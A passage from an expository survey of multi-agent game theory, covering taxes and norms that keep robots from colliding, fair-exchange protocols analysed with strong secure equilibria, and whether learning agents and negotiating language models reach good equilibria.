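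Robot 1 can now avoid both collisions and taxes, whatever strategy robot 2 adopts. It keeps to the route as long as robot 2 does. If robot 2 leaves the route, the two are on opposite sides of the grid and can't collide in that round. From then on, robot 1 pays no tax and only has to avoid robot 2. The same is true for robot 2, so in every equilibrium the principal collects no tax, which means that neither robot leaves the route. Each delivers an apple every eight rounds.

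The same tax also makes every equilibrium safe for the robots in the 2020 paper, whose only goal is F far_i. Each robot can follow the route until it arrives. If the other robot leaves the route, it can still drive on to its corner untaxed, even if that means colliding. Each robot can therefore guarantee its goal without being taxed, so again neither robot leaves the route in equilibrium.

Taxing collisions would not work for those robots, even if both had to pay forever afterwards. They could still collide in the centre on the way to their corners. If one swerved, the other could guard the swerving robot's corner until they collided anyway. The principal instead has to tax robots for breaking a rule of the road, so that a robot is liable for leaving its lane but not for being hit.

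### What a tax gains from memory

Hyland and Gutierrez call a tax static if it depends only on the current state and the actions the agents take there. A dynamic tax can also depend on the past, like the payments of a reward machine. The tax for leaving the route is dynamic and uses four internal states to record which robots have left first.

Dynamic taxes can provably guarantee some specifications that static taxes can't, because agents care about their long-run average cost. Suppose the principal wants the robots never to enter the centre cell. Under a static tax, a robot that crosses the centre once and then stays on the edge pays only once, which doesn't change its long-run average. A dynamic tax can depend on past moves, so it can keep charging the robot forever after a single crossing.

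The proof uses a game in which two agents each want to return to certain states infinitely often, while the principal wants them never to enter two particular states. No static tax removes the equilibria in which the agents enter those two states only finitely often. A dynamic tax removes them if it stays high after the first such visit, because some agent can then lower its average cost by never entering those states, while still achieving its goal.

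As with the server, memory can save the designer money. In an example by Najib and Perelli, a robot without a goal of its own moves between four places. The designer wants it to carry goods from t to m through l or r, preferably l because r is under maintenance. Each visit to m is worth 2 to the designer and each visit to l is worth 1. The designer can pay the robot at most 1 per round. Without payment, the robot may go back and forth between t and r forever, which is worth nothing to the designer.

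If the designer pays 1 for each arrival at m from l, the robot repeats the loop t, l, m. The designer's net payoff is (0 + 1 + 2 − 1)/3 = 2/3 per round. Paying only for every second such arrival raises this to 5/6.

Fixed payments do worse. Paying at l alone would give the robot a reason to shuttle between t and l. Paying at m alone leaves it indifferent between l and r, and in the worst case the designer nets only 1/3. Paying at both l and m puts the robot on the right route, but the second payment again reduces the net payoff to 1/3. Checking the remaining combinations by hand shows that none does better. In this example, the designer could get the desired route without memory, but would have to pay twice as much.

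### Which bad equilibria a tax can remove

A tax removes an equilibrium by giving some agent a reason to deviate. Hyland and Gutierrez work out when a principal can do this for a set of bad equilibria at once. They draw a graph in which every node is a combination of strategies, one for each agent. An arrow means that a single agent changes its strategy, that the run changes, and that the agent doesn't lose a goal it was achieving. The principal wants taxes that make every arrow an improvement for the agent that changes its strategy.

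A finite set of bad equilibria can be removed exactly when there is a finite graph of this kind with two properties:

- Every bad equilibrium has an arrow leading out of it.
- Every cycle of deviations involves at least two agents.

A cycle here is a path that starts and ends with the same run. The principal sees only what the agents do, so two combinations of strategies that produce the same run incur the same taxes.

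One agent isn't enough for a cycle. If a robot always takes either the left aisle or the right one, a tax that removed both options would have to make left cheaper than right and right cheaper than left. With a second robot facing the same choice in another part of the warehouse, the principal can tax robot 1 whenever they choose the same side and robot 2 whenever they choose different sides. In each of the four combinations, the taxed robot would rather switch. These deviations form a cycle in which the robots take turns switching, so neither robot's costs have to be contradictory.

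For the converse, the proof constructs the taxes. If no cycle involves only one agent, every chain of deviations by a single agent has a last step. The principal can tax agent i in proportion to the number of steps it still has ahead of it, at c*_i + 1 per step. Each deviation then lowers its tax by at least c*_i + 1, which outweighs any increase in its original costs. (The published formula has the tax rise along the chain, contrary to the stated aim of the proof.)

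Taxes must remove the bad equilibria and leave at least one good one. In the aisle example, the taxes leave none of the four combinations as an equilibrium. If these were the only strategies, there would be no equilibria, and any specification would hold vacuously. A-Nash implementation, the counterpart of strong implementation in the taxation model, excludes this case. Hyland and Gutierrez show that A-Nash implementation is possible exactly when the specification holds in some equilibrium of the game without costs and a tax can remove all the bad equilibria of that game.

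The cycle criterion covers only finite sets of bad equilibria, but a game usually has infinitely many. If the agents' strategies have limited memory, there are only finitely many combinations of strategies, so the criterion applies. In the general case, the principal might need a tax with infinite memory. Finite machines can still sometimes deal with infinitely many bad equilibria, as the tax for leaving the route shows.

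The restriction also affects what a computer can decide. Deciding whether some tax produces at least one good equilibrium is 2EXPTIME-complete, like E-Nash, because the principal can use a tax to cancel all cost differences and then needs only one good equilibrium of the game without costs. Hyland and Gutierrez prove that A-Nash implementation is at least as hard and conjecture that it is harder. They leave open whether any algorithm solves it in general.

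### Where taxes fail and prohibitions work

No tax can produce an equilibrium that the game without costs doesn't have. If a combination of strategies isn't an equilibrium of that game, some agent fails to achieve its goal and could achieve it by deviating. It would still deviate under any tax, because it prefers achieving its goal to any saving. At most, a tax can restore equilibria that the agents' original costs had ruled out, by removing what an agent would save by deviating.

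In the corridor, if the robots want only to reach the opposite ends, the game has no safe equilibrium. No tax can create one, because both robots will pay whatever the principal demands and still drive through each other. Subsidies could do more in the previous section because the agents there had only payoffs, which a large enough payment could always outweigh.

A designer who controls what the robots can do can also disable certain actions. In research on multi-agent systems, a rule that does this is one kind of norm. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, distinguish static norms, which depend only on the current state of the system, from dynamic norms, which have states of their own and can therefore change with circumstances. A dynamic norm corresponds to a dynamic tax, except that it blocks an action instead of penalising it.

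In the corridor, a static norm that bars both robots from the middle cell prevents every collision. Each robot then moves back and forth at its own end. This behaviour becomes an equilibrium because the norm removes the deviations that would otherwise prevent it from being one. Norms can thus create equilibria where taxes can't. Neither robot ever reaches its destination, but that is true of any safe run in the corridor.

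On the open grid, a norm could allow each robot only the next step on the route round the edge. Safety would then hold on every possible run, even if a robot had unknown goals or behaved irrationally. The tax achieves the same only in equilibrium. But a norm of this kind presupposes that someone can physically prevent the forbidden moves, for instance through the robots' motor controllers. A principal who can only observe the robots and send their owners a bill has to rely on taxes. (Some researchers also study norms that agents can violate for a penalty, which are closer to taxes.)

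A robot that joins the system later also has to learn the rules. Huang and colleagues ask whether a newcomer will eventually recognise the current norms by taking part. Checking whether it will do so whatever moves it makes takes only polynomial time. If the answer is no, one can still ask whether it would succeed by choosing its moves cleverly.

### Goals that are matters of degree

The strict order of goal and cost suits a robot that must never collide, but many agents make trade-offs. Hyland and colleagues therefore use formulas whose value can be any number between −1 and 1, and they let the principal change the values of selected propositions. In their example, two firms on a river choose in every round whether to clean their waste water. A firm's utility is 0.2 in a round after it cleans its water and 0.4 in a round after it discharges the water untreated. Each firm tries to keep the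 lowest after-tax utility it ever reaches as high as possible.

With these preferences, a static tax can enforce a permanent ban. If a firm pays 0.5 whenever it discharges untreated water, a single discharge takes its utility to −0.1, and nothing it does later can make up for that. A firm that always cleans never falls below 0, its value in the initial state, so in every equilibrium both firms always clean. A static tax failed to prevent the one-off crossing of the centre cell only because the robots cared about averages.

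With the more flexible preferences, an agent may accept a collision in exchange for other gains unless the formula rules this out, so the designer has to check how the formula combines safety with other goals. Hyland and colleagues show that checking a given incentive scheme is 2EXPTIME-complete, whether the scheme is static or dynamic. Finding a static scheme is also in 2EXPTIME, while their algorithm for finding a dynamic one takes triply exponential time.

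In all these models, the principal is outside the game. In his 2026 dissertation, Hyland also studies agents that give each other incentives by transferring limited resources. In a narrow aisle, a robot with an urgent delivery could then give the other robot some of its resources in return for backing out of the way, provided each can trust the other to keep the agreement.

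## Exchanging goods without a trusted third party

Two robots that meet in a narrow aisle could trade resources for the right of way, but only if each can rely on the other to deliver. Programs that swap digital goods over a network have the same problem. Suppose Alice wants to buy digital art from Bob. Each would happily receive the other's item and keep their own. Above all, neither wants to be wronged, meaning to send an item and never receive one in return.

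A fair exchange protocol must ensure that if at least one participant is honest, the exchange either succeeds for everyone or fails for everyone. Contract signing, for example, needs this guarantee because neither party wants to be bound by a contract that the other has not signed.

A protocol in which both participants simply send their items fails if one of them is dishonest, because a participant who has received the other's item loses nothing by keeping their own. Splitting the items into many small parts doesn't help, since one participant will have everything they need first and can then stop sending. *Fair Exchange in Strand Spaces* (2009) states that it has long been known that a deterministic protocol for fair exchange must rely on a trusted third party.

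### A third party that acts only on complaints

Alice and Bob could both send their items to a third party, which passes them on once it has both. This is reliable but inefficient, because the third party has to handle every exchange. In an optimistic protocol, the third party acts only when someone complains.

Brice, Raskin and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect*, analyse an optimistic protocol that Zhou and Gollmann published in 1997. Alice sends Bob a message and wants a receipt that he can't later deny, while Bob wants proof that the message came from her. If all goes well, the protocol has four steps:

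1. Alice sends the message in encrypted form, with a signed statement that it comes from her.
2. Bob returns a signed receipt for the encrypted message.
3. Alice sends the key, with another signed statement.
4. Bob returns a signed receipt for the key.

Alice's two statements make up Bob's proof, and Bob's two receipts make up hers. If Bob doesn't reply in step 2, Alice stops, and he is left with a text he can't read. After step 3, Bob has the message and his proof, but Alice still lacks the second receipt. If it doesn't arrive, she can send the key to the third party, which publishes it with a signed confirmation. The confirmation replaces Alice's missing receipt. Bob can also use it as his proof if Alice goes to the third party without having sent him the key.

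Alice's first message sets a deadline for complaints. Without one, Bob could never be sure that she wouldn't obtain the confirmation later. After the deadline, he can ask the third party whether it has the key. If it doesn't, the exchange is cancelled.

Participants also need to wait long enough before they complain. In a simpler example by Brice and colleagues, Alice sends her item by time 7, Bob sends his by time 12, and the network should deliver each within 6 time units. Both items should therefore arrive by time 18, and the protocol allows no complaint before time 23. If the network is slower, someone may call in the third party unnecessarily, but nobody is wronged.

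### Why Nash equilibrium is too weak a test

Without a trusted third party, a designer might rely on self-interest to keep the participants honest. According to *A Rational Approach to Cryptographic Protocols* (2010), rational parties won't send their secrets without an incentive, because not sending weakly dominates sending, meaning it is never worse and sometimes better. If both parties have an incentive, honest behaviour is a Nash equilibrium, because a party that cheats loses or "at least does not gain anything".

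That last possibility is a problem, because an agent that neither gains nor loses by cheating might still cheat, out of malice or carelessness.

Suppose Alice and Bob each decide once, at the same time, whether to send their item, and each one's only goal is not to be wronged. If both send, they are in Nash equilibrium, because both achieve their goals. But if Alice kept her item while Bob sent his, she would still achieve her goal and Bob would be wronged. Similarly, a replica manager whose only goal was to serve clients could leave the other waiting forever and still achieve its own goal.

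Earlier game models of exchange often have this gap. Brice and colleagues note that the file-sharing protocol RatFish relies on Nash equilibria between two players. They also discuss a 2004 formal model of rational exchange and call its assumption that nobody deviates merely to hurt someone else optimistic. They point out that a two-player model can't represent a group that conspires against a third player.

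### Strong secure equilibrium

The secure equilibria from the section on the shared resource rule out such harm by a single agent. Brice and colleagues extend the idea to groups. Take one strategy for each agent. A group has a harmful deviation if its members can change their strategies, while everyone else's stay the same, so that:

- no member of the group is worse off than before;
- at least one agent outside the group is worse off than before.

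A strong secure equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no group can harm an outsider by changing its strategies without also harming one of its own members.

For the single exchange between Alice and Bob, the two kinds of equilibrium compare as follows. (The tables and calculations in this section are hand derivations, except where a source appears by name.)

| Who sends | Who is wronged | Nash equilibrium? | Strong secure equilibrium? |
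|---|---|---|---|
| both | nobody | yes | no |
| only Alice | Alice | no | yes |
| only Bob | Bob | no | yes |
| neither | nobody | yes | yes |

In the rows where only one of them sends, the outcome is a strong secure equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium. If only Alice sends, she would do better to keep her item, which rules out a Nash equilibrium. But the definition of a strong secure equilibrium is only about harm, and here nobody can make things worse for anyone, because Alice is already wronged and Bob has sent nothing that he could lose.

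Brice and colleagues therefore require more of a safe protocol. Nobody may be wronged when everyone follows it, and no group may be able to depart from it and wrong an outsider without also wronging one of its own members. There can be several ways to follow a protocol, because it may leave open how long to wait, for example. They prove that a protocol is safe exactly when every way of following it is a strong secure equilibrium in which nobody is wronged. Every agent then achieves its goal, so each way of following the protocol is also a Nash equilibrium.

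Only the last row of the table passes this test, and no exchange takes place in that row. Taking turns doesn't help, because whoever sends last can refuse. Without a third party, no safe protocol completes a single exchange between two agents.

Allowing groups to deviate makes no difference with two agents, because a group of two leaves no outsider to harm, but it does in the voting game. If five players take turns using the data, four of them can vote only for one another and lock out the fifth without losing access themselves. The rotation is therefore not a strong secure equilibrium, although it is in the core, which considers only deviations by players who currently fail. Under the published majority rule, no arrangement that serves every player is a strong secure equilibrium when there are three or more players, because either the last player can shut out the others or they can shut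 out the last player. The rule that reserves every second access for the player that has waited longest removes this danger, because no vote can override it.

### Three agents and endless exchanges

Repetition can sometimes replace the trusted third party. In an example by Brice and colleagues, Alice, Bob and Charlie each have infinitely many items to send to both of the others. An agent scams another if it receives an item and never sends the one it owes in return. An agent is wronged in either of two cases:

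- Another agent scams it.
- Some item due to it never arrives, and it has not scammed anyone itself.

An agent that cheats successfully is therefore satisfied even if nobody ever deals with it again. This is more pessimistic than the file-sharing model, where the threat of losing future downloads could keep two peers honest. Here that threat is not enough for two agents, because once Bob has sent his item, Alice can keep her own and remain satisfied forever.

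A third agent makes the threat effective. To exchange items, Alice and Bob each give their item to Charlie, who passes the items on once he has both. The agents take turns in this role, and if one cheats, the others stop all exchanges with it.

Nobody has to trust Charlie. He could give Alice Bob's item without collecting hers, but Bob would then stop dealing with both of them. Alice would be satisfied because she had scammed Bob, but Charlie would be wronged, since he would never receive another item from Bob and had scammed nobody himself. A rational Charlie therefore refuses to help Alice scam Bob, and she can't do it without him.

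Other ways of cheating also fail. If each item is useful only to its intended recipient, Charlie gains nothing by keeping both and loses his future exchanges. Alice and Charlie could shut Bob out and trade with each other, but neither would receive the items Bob owes them.

But the order of the exchanges matters. Suppose Bob gives Charlie the item meant for Alice and, at the same time, gives Alice the item meant for Charlie. Alice and Charlie can then swap these items and send Bob nothing. The attack succeeds because both have scammed Bob, so neither is wronged.

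Bob can prevent this by waiting for the item he is owed before he sends another to either of the other two. He then stops after the first theft, so only one of them can have scammed him, and the other is wronged. He doesn't need to know who cheated, and a slow network delays the exchanges but doesn't end them.

Brice and colleagues compare this with a ride-sharing app that acts as an intermediary between drivers and travellers. Neither side has to trust the company, because both know that if it cheated, people would stop using the app and its profits would end.

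### When the exchanges end or a cheat comes back

Charlie stays honest because cheating would lose him future exchanges. If everyone knows which exchange is the last, the intermediary in that exchange has already received everything he is owed and can help one side cheat the other without losing anything. If the agents drop that exchange because it is unsafe, the one before it becomes the last and has the same problem, and so on until no safe exchange remains.

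The protocol works better if nobody knows when the exchanges will end. Suppose an agent gains 3 by receiving an item and loses 1 by giving one away, so each honest exchange is worth 2 to each agent. In each cycle, every pair exchanges items once, and another cycle follows with probability p. Suppose Alice and Bob are the last pair to exchange in a cycle. If Alice scams Bob, she saves 1, but she and Charlie each lose an exchange worth 2 in every later cycle. The expected number of later cycles is p/(1 − p), so their expected combined loss is 4p/(1 − p).

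Without a bribe, Charlie has no reason to help, because he only loses by helping. If Alice can bribe him, cheating benefits the two of them together only if p is below 1/5.

Even with a high p, a single valuable item can tempt them to cheat. At p = 0.8, their future exchanges with Bob are worth a combined 16 to them, so they gain by cheating if the item Alice owes him is worth more than 16 to her. In the original model, bribes cannot work because no payment makes up for being wronged.

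Excluding cheats also works only if they stay out. If Charlie can return under a new name and the others accept him on equal terms, he no longer loses future exchanges by helping Alice, and the protocol stops being safe. Requiring every newcomer to give away one item before receiving any can restore the deterrent. Alice and Charlie would then lose 2 between them by taking new names, which is more than the 1 that Alice saved. The drawback is that honest newcomers also have to give away an item.

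An owner who uses two names at once is harder to deter. If the same person controls Alice and Charlie and is satisfied once Alice has scammed Bob, that person won't care that Charlie is shut out.

### Hostile, trusted and self-sacrificing agents

*Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* explains how to choose agents' goals to model some agents as fully hostile or fully trusted rather than merely rational. A fully hostile agent has a goal that always holds, so nothing can harm it and it can join any attack. A fully trusted agent counts as wronged whenever anyone else is wronged, so no group that includes it can wrong an outsider without wronging one of its own members.

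The third party in Zhou and Gollmann's protocol is a trusted agent of this kind. The network is also an agent in the model. No outcome can harm it, so it may help any attacker, but Brice and colleagues assume that it eventually delivers every message. Without this assumption, the network could deliver Bob's item to Alice and withhold hers from Bob forever. Complaining wouldn't help Bob, because Alice would already have sent her item.

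How much the agents can achieve with Charlie as intermediary depends on his goal:

| Charlie | Is a single exchange between Alice and Bob safe? | Are endless exchanges among all three safe? |
|---|---|---|
| trusted | yes | yes |
| rational | no | yes |
| hostile | no | no |

Real attackers may also sacrifice an accomplice. Brice and colleagues discuss a protocol by Baum-Waidner and Waidner that lets n parties sign a contract. Over n + 1 rounds, the parties exchange increasingly strong promises to sign, and the last promise counts as the signature. Up to n − 1 of them may be dishonest, and some might accept going without a signed contract so that another can cheat the honest party. With the usual goals, this wouldn't count as an attack, because a member of the dishonest group is wronged.

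Brice and colleagues solve this by changing the goals. A party that has signed but has no complete contract now counts as wronged only if a party that has one singles it out. A party that cheats successfully can therefore single out the honest party and spare its accomplices, so the definition now covers the attack.

### Checking a protocol and finding one

A program checks whether a protocol is safe by searching for a pair of runs. In the first, every agent follows the protocol. In the second, one or more agents deviate at some point, which leaves another agent worse off than in the first run but doesn't hurt any agent that deviated. The protocol is safe if no such pair exists.

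Finding a safe protocol is harder. Brice and colleagues turn the problem into a game between Prover and Challenger. Prover proposes each step, and Challenger either accepts it or makes the agent taking that step deviate. The game records which agents have deviated. If nobody deviates, Prover must produce the outcome the designer wants. If somebody does, Challenger wins when some agent is wronged but no deviating agent is. A suitable protocol exists exactly when Prover can force a win.

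The complexity depends on how the agents' goals are described. In the parity games used here, each state carries a separate number for every agent. Goals that depend on more of the history need parity automata, like those that EVE builds. Brice and colleagues prove these results:

| Question | Parity games | Goals given by parity automata |
|---|---|---|
| Is a given protocol safe? (one machine describes all agents) | coNP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
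| Is a given protocol safe? (one machine per agent) | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Does a safe protocol with the desired outcome exist? | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |

*Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* covers only the last row, the one that matters for designing a new protocol. Checking an existing protocol is easier, and takes polynomial time for any fixed number of agents with either kind of goal.

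Zhou and Gollmann's protocol has four agents, including the network and the third party, so only 14 groups could attack an outsider. The number of messages matters more, because each state has to record which messages the agents have sent or delivered. The model of this protocol has 11 such actions and four agents that take turns, which gives at most 2^11 × 4 = 8,192 states. Each additional action doubles this maximum. When three parties sign a contract with Baum-Waidner and Waidner's protocol, the 24 promises alone allow over 16 million combinations, although many can never occur.

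Kremer and Raskin had already verified Zhou and Gollmann's protocol in 2003 by writing out, in the logic ATL, what the participants must and must not be able to force. Brice and colleagues report that these conditions are equivalent to the protocol being a strong secure equilibrium. With their method, the analyst only has to state when each agent is wronged and what the protocol should achieve, and the conditions follow.

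The method treats encryption as unbreakable and assumes that every agent can see all the others' actions. Real participants can't, but Brice and colleagues argue that a safety check should still assume this, because an attacker might guess the right move by luck. Assuming full visibility is riskier when an algorithm searches for a new protocol, because the protocol it finds might require honest agents to react to something they can't observe.

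## Agents that learn: do they reach the good equilibria?

All the results so far assume that the agents play an equilibrium, but they don't explain how the agents would find one. In practice, an owner often trains an agent by trial and error, or lets a language model choose each action. Both kinds of agent can settle into behaviour that no equilibrium produces. They also tend to act partly at random, so the equilibrium questions have to be restated for systems that involve chance. (The calculations in this section are hand derivations, except where a source appears by name.)

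### When chance enters the system

In a stochastic game, the agents' actions determine only how likely each next state is. The agents may also choose their actions at random, so one set of strategies can produce many different runs. The designer usually requires the specification to hold with probability one. This ignores runs that are possible but have probability zero, such as a fair coin landing heads forever.

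*Rational Verification for Probabilistic Systems* (Gutierrez, Hammond and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a sender and a receiver on a noisy link. In every round, each either communicates or stays idle. If both communicate, the link loses the next block of data with probability p and otherwise delivers it. After a loss, they start again from the first block. Both want the whole transmission to succeed eventually.

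No strategies can guarantee this on every run, because the link might keep losing blocks forever. But if both agents always communicate, they succeed with probability one. With three blocks and p = 1/2, they need 14 rounds on average.

Staying idle forever is also an equilibrium, because neither agent can start the transmission alone. The answer to E-Nash is therefore yes, and the answer to A-Nash is no. Binding agreements would help, because the two agents could then switch to communicating together. Gutierrez and colleagues note that the transmission succeeds with probability one under every strategy profile in the core.

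In their other example, servers send messages to one another's inboxes, and some messages get lost. A server must take a message out when its inbox is full. Each server wants every message it sends to be read eventually, and it can resend a message until that happens. It can therefore force its goal with probability one, so the answers to E-Nash and A-Nash are both yes. (A server that never sends anything also achieves this goal, so the guarantee doesn't mean that any messages are exchanged.)

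When agents want their goals to hold with probability one, both questions are 2EXPTIME-complete, as they are without chance. The algorithm resembles EVE's, but punishment has to work in every state that chance could lead to after a deviation. Chance also makes ordinary model checking harder. Deciding whether a single agent can satisfy an LTL formula with probability one is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the equilibrium questions are no longer in a harder class than model checking.

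This definition treats goals as all or nothing, so an agent that could raise its probability of success from 0.3 to 0.9 has no reason to do so. In *Rational Verification with Quantitative Probabilistic Goals*, Hyland, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) instead assume that agents maximise the probability of achieving their goals, but still require the specification to hold with probability one. They prove that E-Nash is then undecidable, so no algorithm can answer it correctly for every game. This is true even for three agents that take turns and use deterministic strategies.

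In the proof, one agent has to simulate a simple computer with two counters, and it represents each counter's value by the number of times it goes round a loop. The other two agents can leave the game. If the first agent miscounts, one of the others has a better chance of winning by leaving. The game has an equilibrium that satisfies the specification exactly when the computer never halts, and no algorithm can decide in general whether such a computer halts.

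Restricting the agents' memory makes the problem decidable:

| Strategies | Does some equilibrium satisfy the specification? | Do the given strategies form an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| any deterministic strategy | undecidable | 2EXPTIME-complete, if they have finite memory |
| can't react to others' actions, only to states | undecidable | 2EXPTIME-complete, if they have finite memory |
| memory of limited size | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
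| no memory | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

Finding some equilibrium is easier than finding a good one. Hyland and colleagues point out that an earlier algorithm always finds an equilibrium if the agents take turns. But it may return an equilibrium in which every agent fails with probability 1, even if there is another in which they all succeed.

Existing tools handle part of this problem. *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (2020) presents methods for games between two groups of agents, in a class related to games that are certain to stop. *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) extends the approach to any number of groups and implements it in the tool PRISM-games. The methods in both papers look for an equilibrium with the highest total payoff or the lowest total cost. A good result therefore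 shows that a good equilibrium exists, but the agents might still play a worse one.

### Learning strategies by trial and error

Checking given strategies is easier than finding good ones, so a learning algorithm could propose strategies for a verifier to check. But an exact check requires knowing all the probabilities in the game. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) studies agents that don't know these probabilities and learn by playing many episodes.

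Each episode ends after a limited number of steps, so a goal is an LTL formula about a finite sequence of states. GF served then holds exactly when service happens in the last step. G(request → F served) still requires an answer to every request, but before the episode ends. Starvation freedom as defined earlier needs infinite runs, which Adalat and colleagues leave to future work.

Every agent has a goal and a required probability of achieving it. The aim is to find strategies that give a chosen agent its required probability and form a 0.05-equilibrium, in which no agent can raise its probability of success by more than 0.05 by changing only its own strategy. The procedure has five steps.

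1. Convert each goal into an automaton that follows the episode and determines at the end whether the goal holds.
2. Train all the agents together. An agent receives 1 at the end of an episode if it has achieved its goal and 0 otherwise, so without discounting its expected reward equals its probability of success.
3. Take one agent at a time, freeze the strategies of the others, and train it further to see how much it can gain. Add up the gains of all agents.
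4. If the total is above 0.05, train all the agents for up to 25% longer and repeat the test.
5. Estimate each agent's probability of success from new episodes.

The equilibrium requirement is therefore a test that triggers more training. The procedure returns the final strategies even if they still fail it.

Adalat and colleagues tried this on eight games, training the agents five times in each with different random seeds. They evaluated every result on 1,000 new episodes. The table shows the average results for the best learning method in each game, including the gains the search found after training.

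| Game | Goal | Required probability | Measured probability | Total gain found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit, one intruder | guard: keep the intruder from its target | 0.10 | 0.979 | 0.000 |
| | intruder: reach the target without a collision | 0.75 | 0.020 | |
| Capture, one intruder | guard: make contact with the intruder | 0.30 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| | intruder: avoid the guard and all collisions | 0.50 | 1.000 | |
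| Pursuit, two intruders | guard: as above | 0.50 | 0.011 | 0.008 |
| | each intruder: as above | 0.10 | 0.975 | |
| Capture, two intruders | guard: as above | 0.05 | 0.030 | 0.002 |
| | each intruder: as above | 0.80 | 0.969 | |
| Coins | collect a coin of one's own colour before any other | 0.40 for both | 0.507, 0.503 | 0.044 |
| Stag Hunt | hunt stag together twice in a row, then always act alike | 0.90 for both | 1.000, 1.000 | 0.000 |
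| Commons Harvest | collect an apple and never get zapped | 0.80, 0.70, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.817, 0.608, 0.001, 0.005 | 0.206 |
| Territory | be the first to claim a resource, and the only one at that moment | 0.25, 0.20 | 0.923, 0.054 | 0.031 |

The paper's main results cover only the most successful agent in each game. That agent succeeds more than 90% of the time in six of the eight games. Coins and Stag Hunt are the only games in which all the agents reach their required probabilities on average. Some failures are unavoidable because guards and intruders have opposing goals.

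Commons Harvest most resembles the shared resource discussed earlier. Four agents gather apples in the same field and can disable one another with a beam. Two of them almost never achieve their goal, although the results don't show whether they found no apples or were disabled. The agent with a measured probability of 0.608 clearly reached its required 0.70 in three of the five training runs. In the other two, its average was at most about 0.4, so the same training led to quite different outcomes.

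Stag Hunt has a bad equilibrium in which both agents always hunt hare. Both fail, and neither can bring about a joint stag hunt alone. Nash-Q, the best learning method in this game, computes an equilibrium of a one-round game in each state. When there were several equilibria, Adalat and colleagues had it pick the one with the highest total value. This rule favours the good equilibrium, but agents with separate owners may not share that preference.

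### What the learning experiments guarantee

With 1,000 episodes, the estimated probability of success is within 0.043 of the true one with 95% confidence, however the agents learned their strategies. An equilibrium always exists, because episodes are finite and the agents may randomise. Even the matching game with two bits has one, in which both agents toss a coin and each succeeds with probability 1/2.

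It is much less certain that the learned strategies are close to an equilibrium. Adalat and colleagues prove that Nash-Q converges to one under certain conditions, but Nash-Q finished within the 96-hour limit only in Stag Hunt. The other methods have no such guarantee. The search for profitable deviations can miss some, and it measures each gain over only 32 to 96 episodes. For two agents and 32 episodes, they put the margin of error at about 0.52, ten times the tolerance of 0.05 they aim for. Reducing the margin to that level would take about 3,500 episodes.

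The search can be misleading, as the capture game with one intruder shows. Adalat and colleagues calculate that the intruder can limit the guard's probability of success to about 0.13. The guard therefore succeeds with probability at most about 0.18 in any 0.05-equilibrium, so training cannot produce one that gives it the required 0.30.

They don't mention that the same figure shows the learned strategies are not a 0.05-equilibrium, even though the search found no gain. Whatever strategy the intruder uses, the guard has a reply that succeeds with probability at least 0.13. In any 0.05-equilibrium, the guard must then succeed with probability at least 0.08, but the trained guard almost never makes contact.

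### Language models that negotiate

Language-model agents usually receive their goals in a prompt, without being trained for the game they play. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, had two copies of the same model divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. One agent values A at 2 per unit and B at 1, and the other values A at 1 and B at 2. Their combined value is 400 if each takes all of the good it prefers, and 300 if they split both goods evenly.

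The main measure of rationality is efficiency, the combined value the agents achieve divided by 400. Albayaydh and Zhao compared free conversation, a fixed message format, and the same format with a program that checks every message before delivery. The program checks, for example, that messages come in the right order, that the agents don't divide more than there is, and that nobody changes the deadline. It returns invalid messages to the sender. If a valid offer is worse for the sender than its previous one, which looks like a mistake, the program delivers it with a warning.

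Each row of the table covers 30 negotiations:

| Model | Condition | Agreement reached | Mean efficiency of agreements | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | free conversation | 90% | 0.753 | 0.102 |
| | fixed format | 100% | 0.758 | 0.152 |
| | fixed format with checks | 100% | 0.782 | 0.083 |
| Llama 4 Scout | free conversation | 93% | 0.761 | 0.093 |
| | fixed format | 100% | 0.835 | 0.066 |
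| | fixed format with checks | 100% | 0.828 | 0.058 |

Albayaydh and Zhao read the three free conversations in which Llama 3.1 had apparently failed and found that two had ended in agreements their software missed. The true success rate was therefore about 97%, and the format made less difference than the table suggests.

They conclude that the checks make outcomes more predictable with both models. The evidence is good only for Llama 3.1, since the other model's drop from 0.066 to 0.058 could easily be due to chance with so few negotiations.

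Agents can play an equilibrium and still have low efficiency. Suppose both insist on half of each good and refuse anything else. If only one demands more, there is no deal, so neither can gain that way. The even split is then a Nash equilibrium with an efficiency of 0.75. Low efficiency could therefore mean either that the agents reason badly or that they are stuck in a bad equilibrium.

Albayaydh and Zhao also ran an auction in which three bidders valued an item at 40, 65 and 90. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy. The bidder with the highest value won all 30 auctions with each model. In that role, Llama 4 Scout bid 90 every time, whereas Llama 3.1 did so only once and otherwise bid between 75 and 100. Albayaydh and Zhao consider this the study's most striking result, because it suggests that a mechanism's theoretical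 guarantee may not hold for the agents that use it.

However, Llama 3.1's bids didn't reduce its payoff. If the other two bidders bid their true values, it pays 65 whatever winning bid it makes. The bidder who values the item at 65 can't gain by bidding more, since it would have to pay at least 75 to win. All these outcomes are therefore Nash equilibria. The experiment shows that Llama 3.1 doesn't reliably follow its dominant strategy, which could lower its payoff against different rivals, but not that it played badly in these auctions.

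In a third experiment, three agents had to divide five tasks and agreed in only one of 24 attempts. Albayaydh and Zhao attribute this partly to a flaw in their setup, which gave the agents the same strict instructions in what was meant to be free conversation. The study is weak evidence about language models in general because it covers only two models from one family.

Run-time checks also can't replace a proof of starvation freedom, because no finite sequence of messages can violate a liveness property. The program could instead enforce a deadline, such as requiring an answer to every request within ten rounds. The designer must then decide what the program does when an agent misses the deadline.

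### Three causes of failure

If agents starve one another in an experiment, the cause determines what a designer should change:

- **A bad equilibrium:** the agents play an equilibrium that violates the specification. The designer needs different rules, goals or payments, or has to steer the agents towards a better equilibrium.
- **A missed equilibrium:** a good equilibrium exists, but the agents' strategies don't form an equilibrium at all. Better training or advice may be enough.
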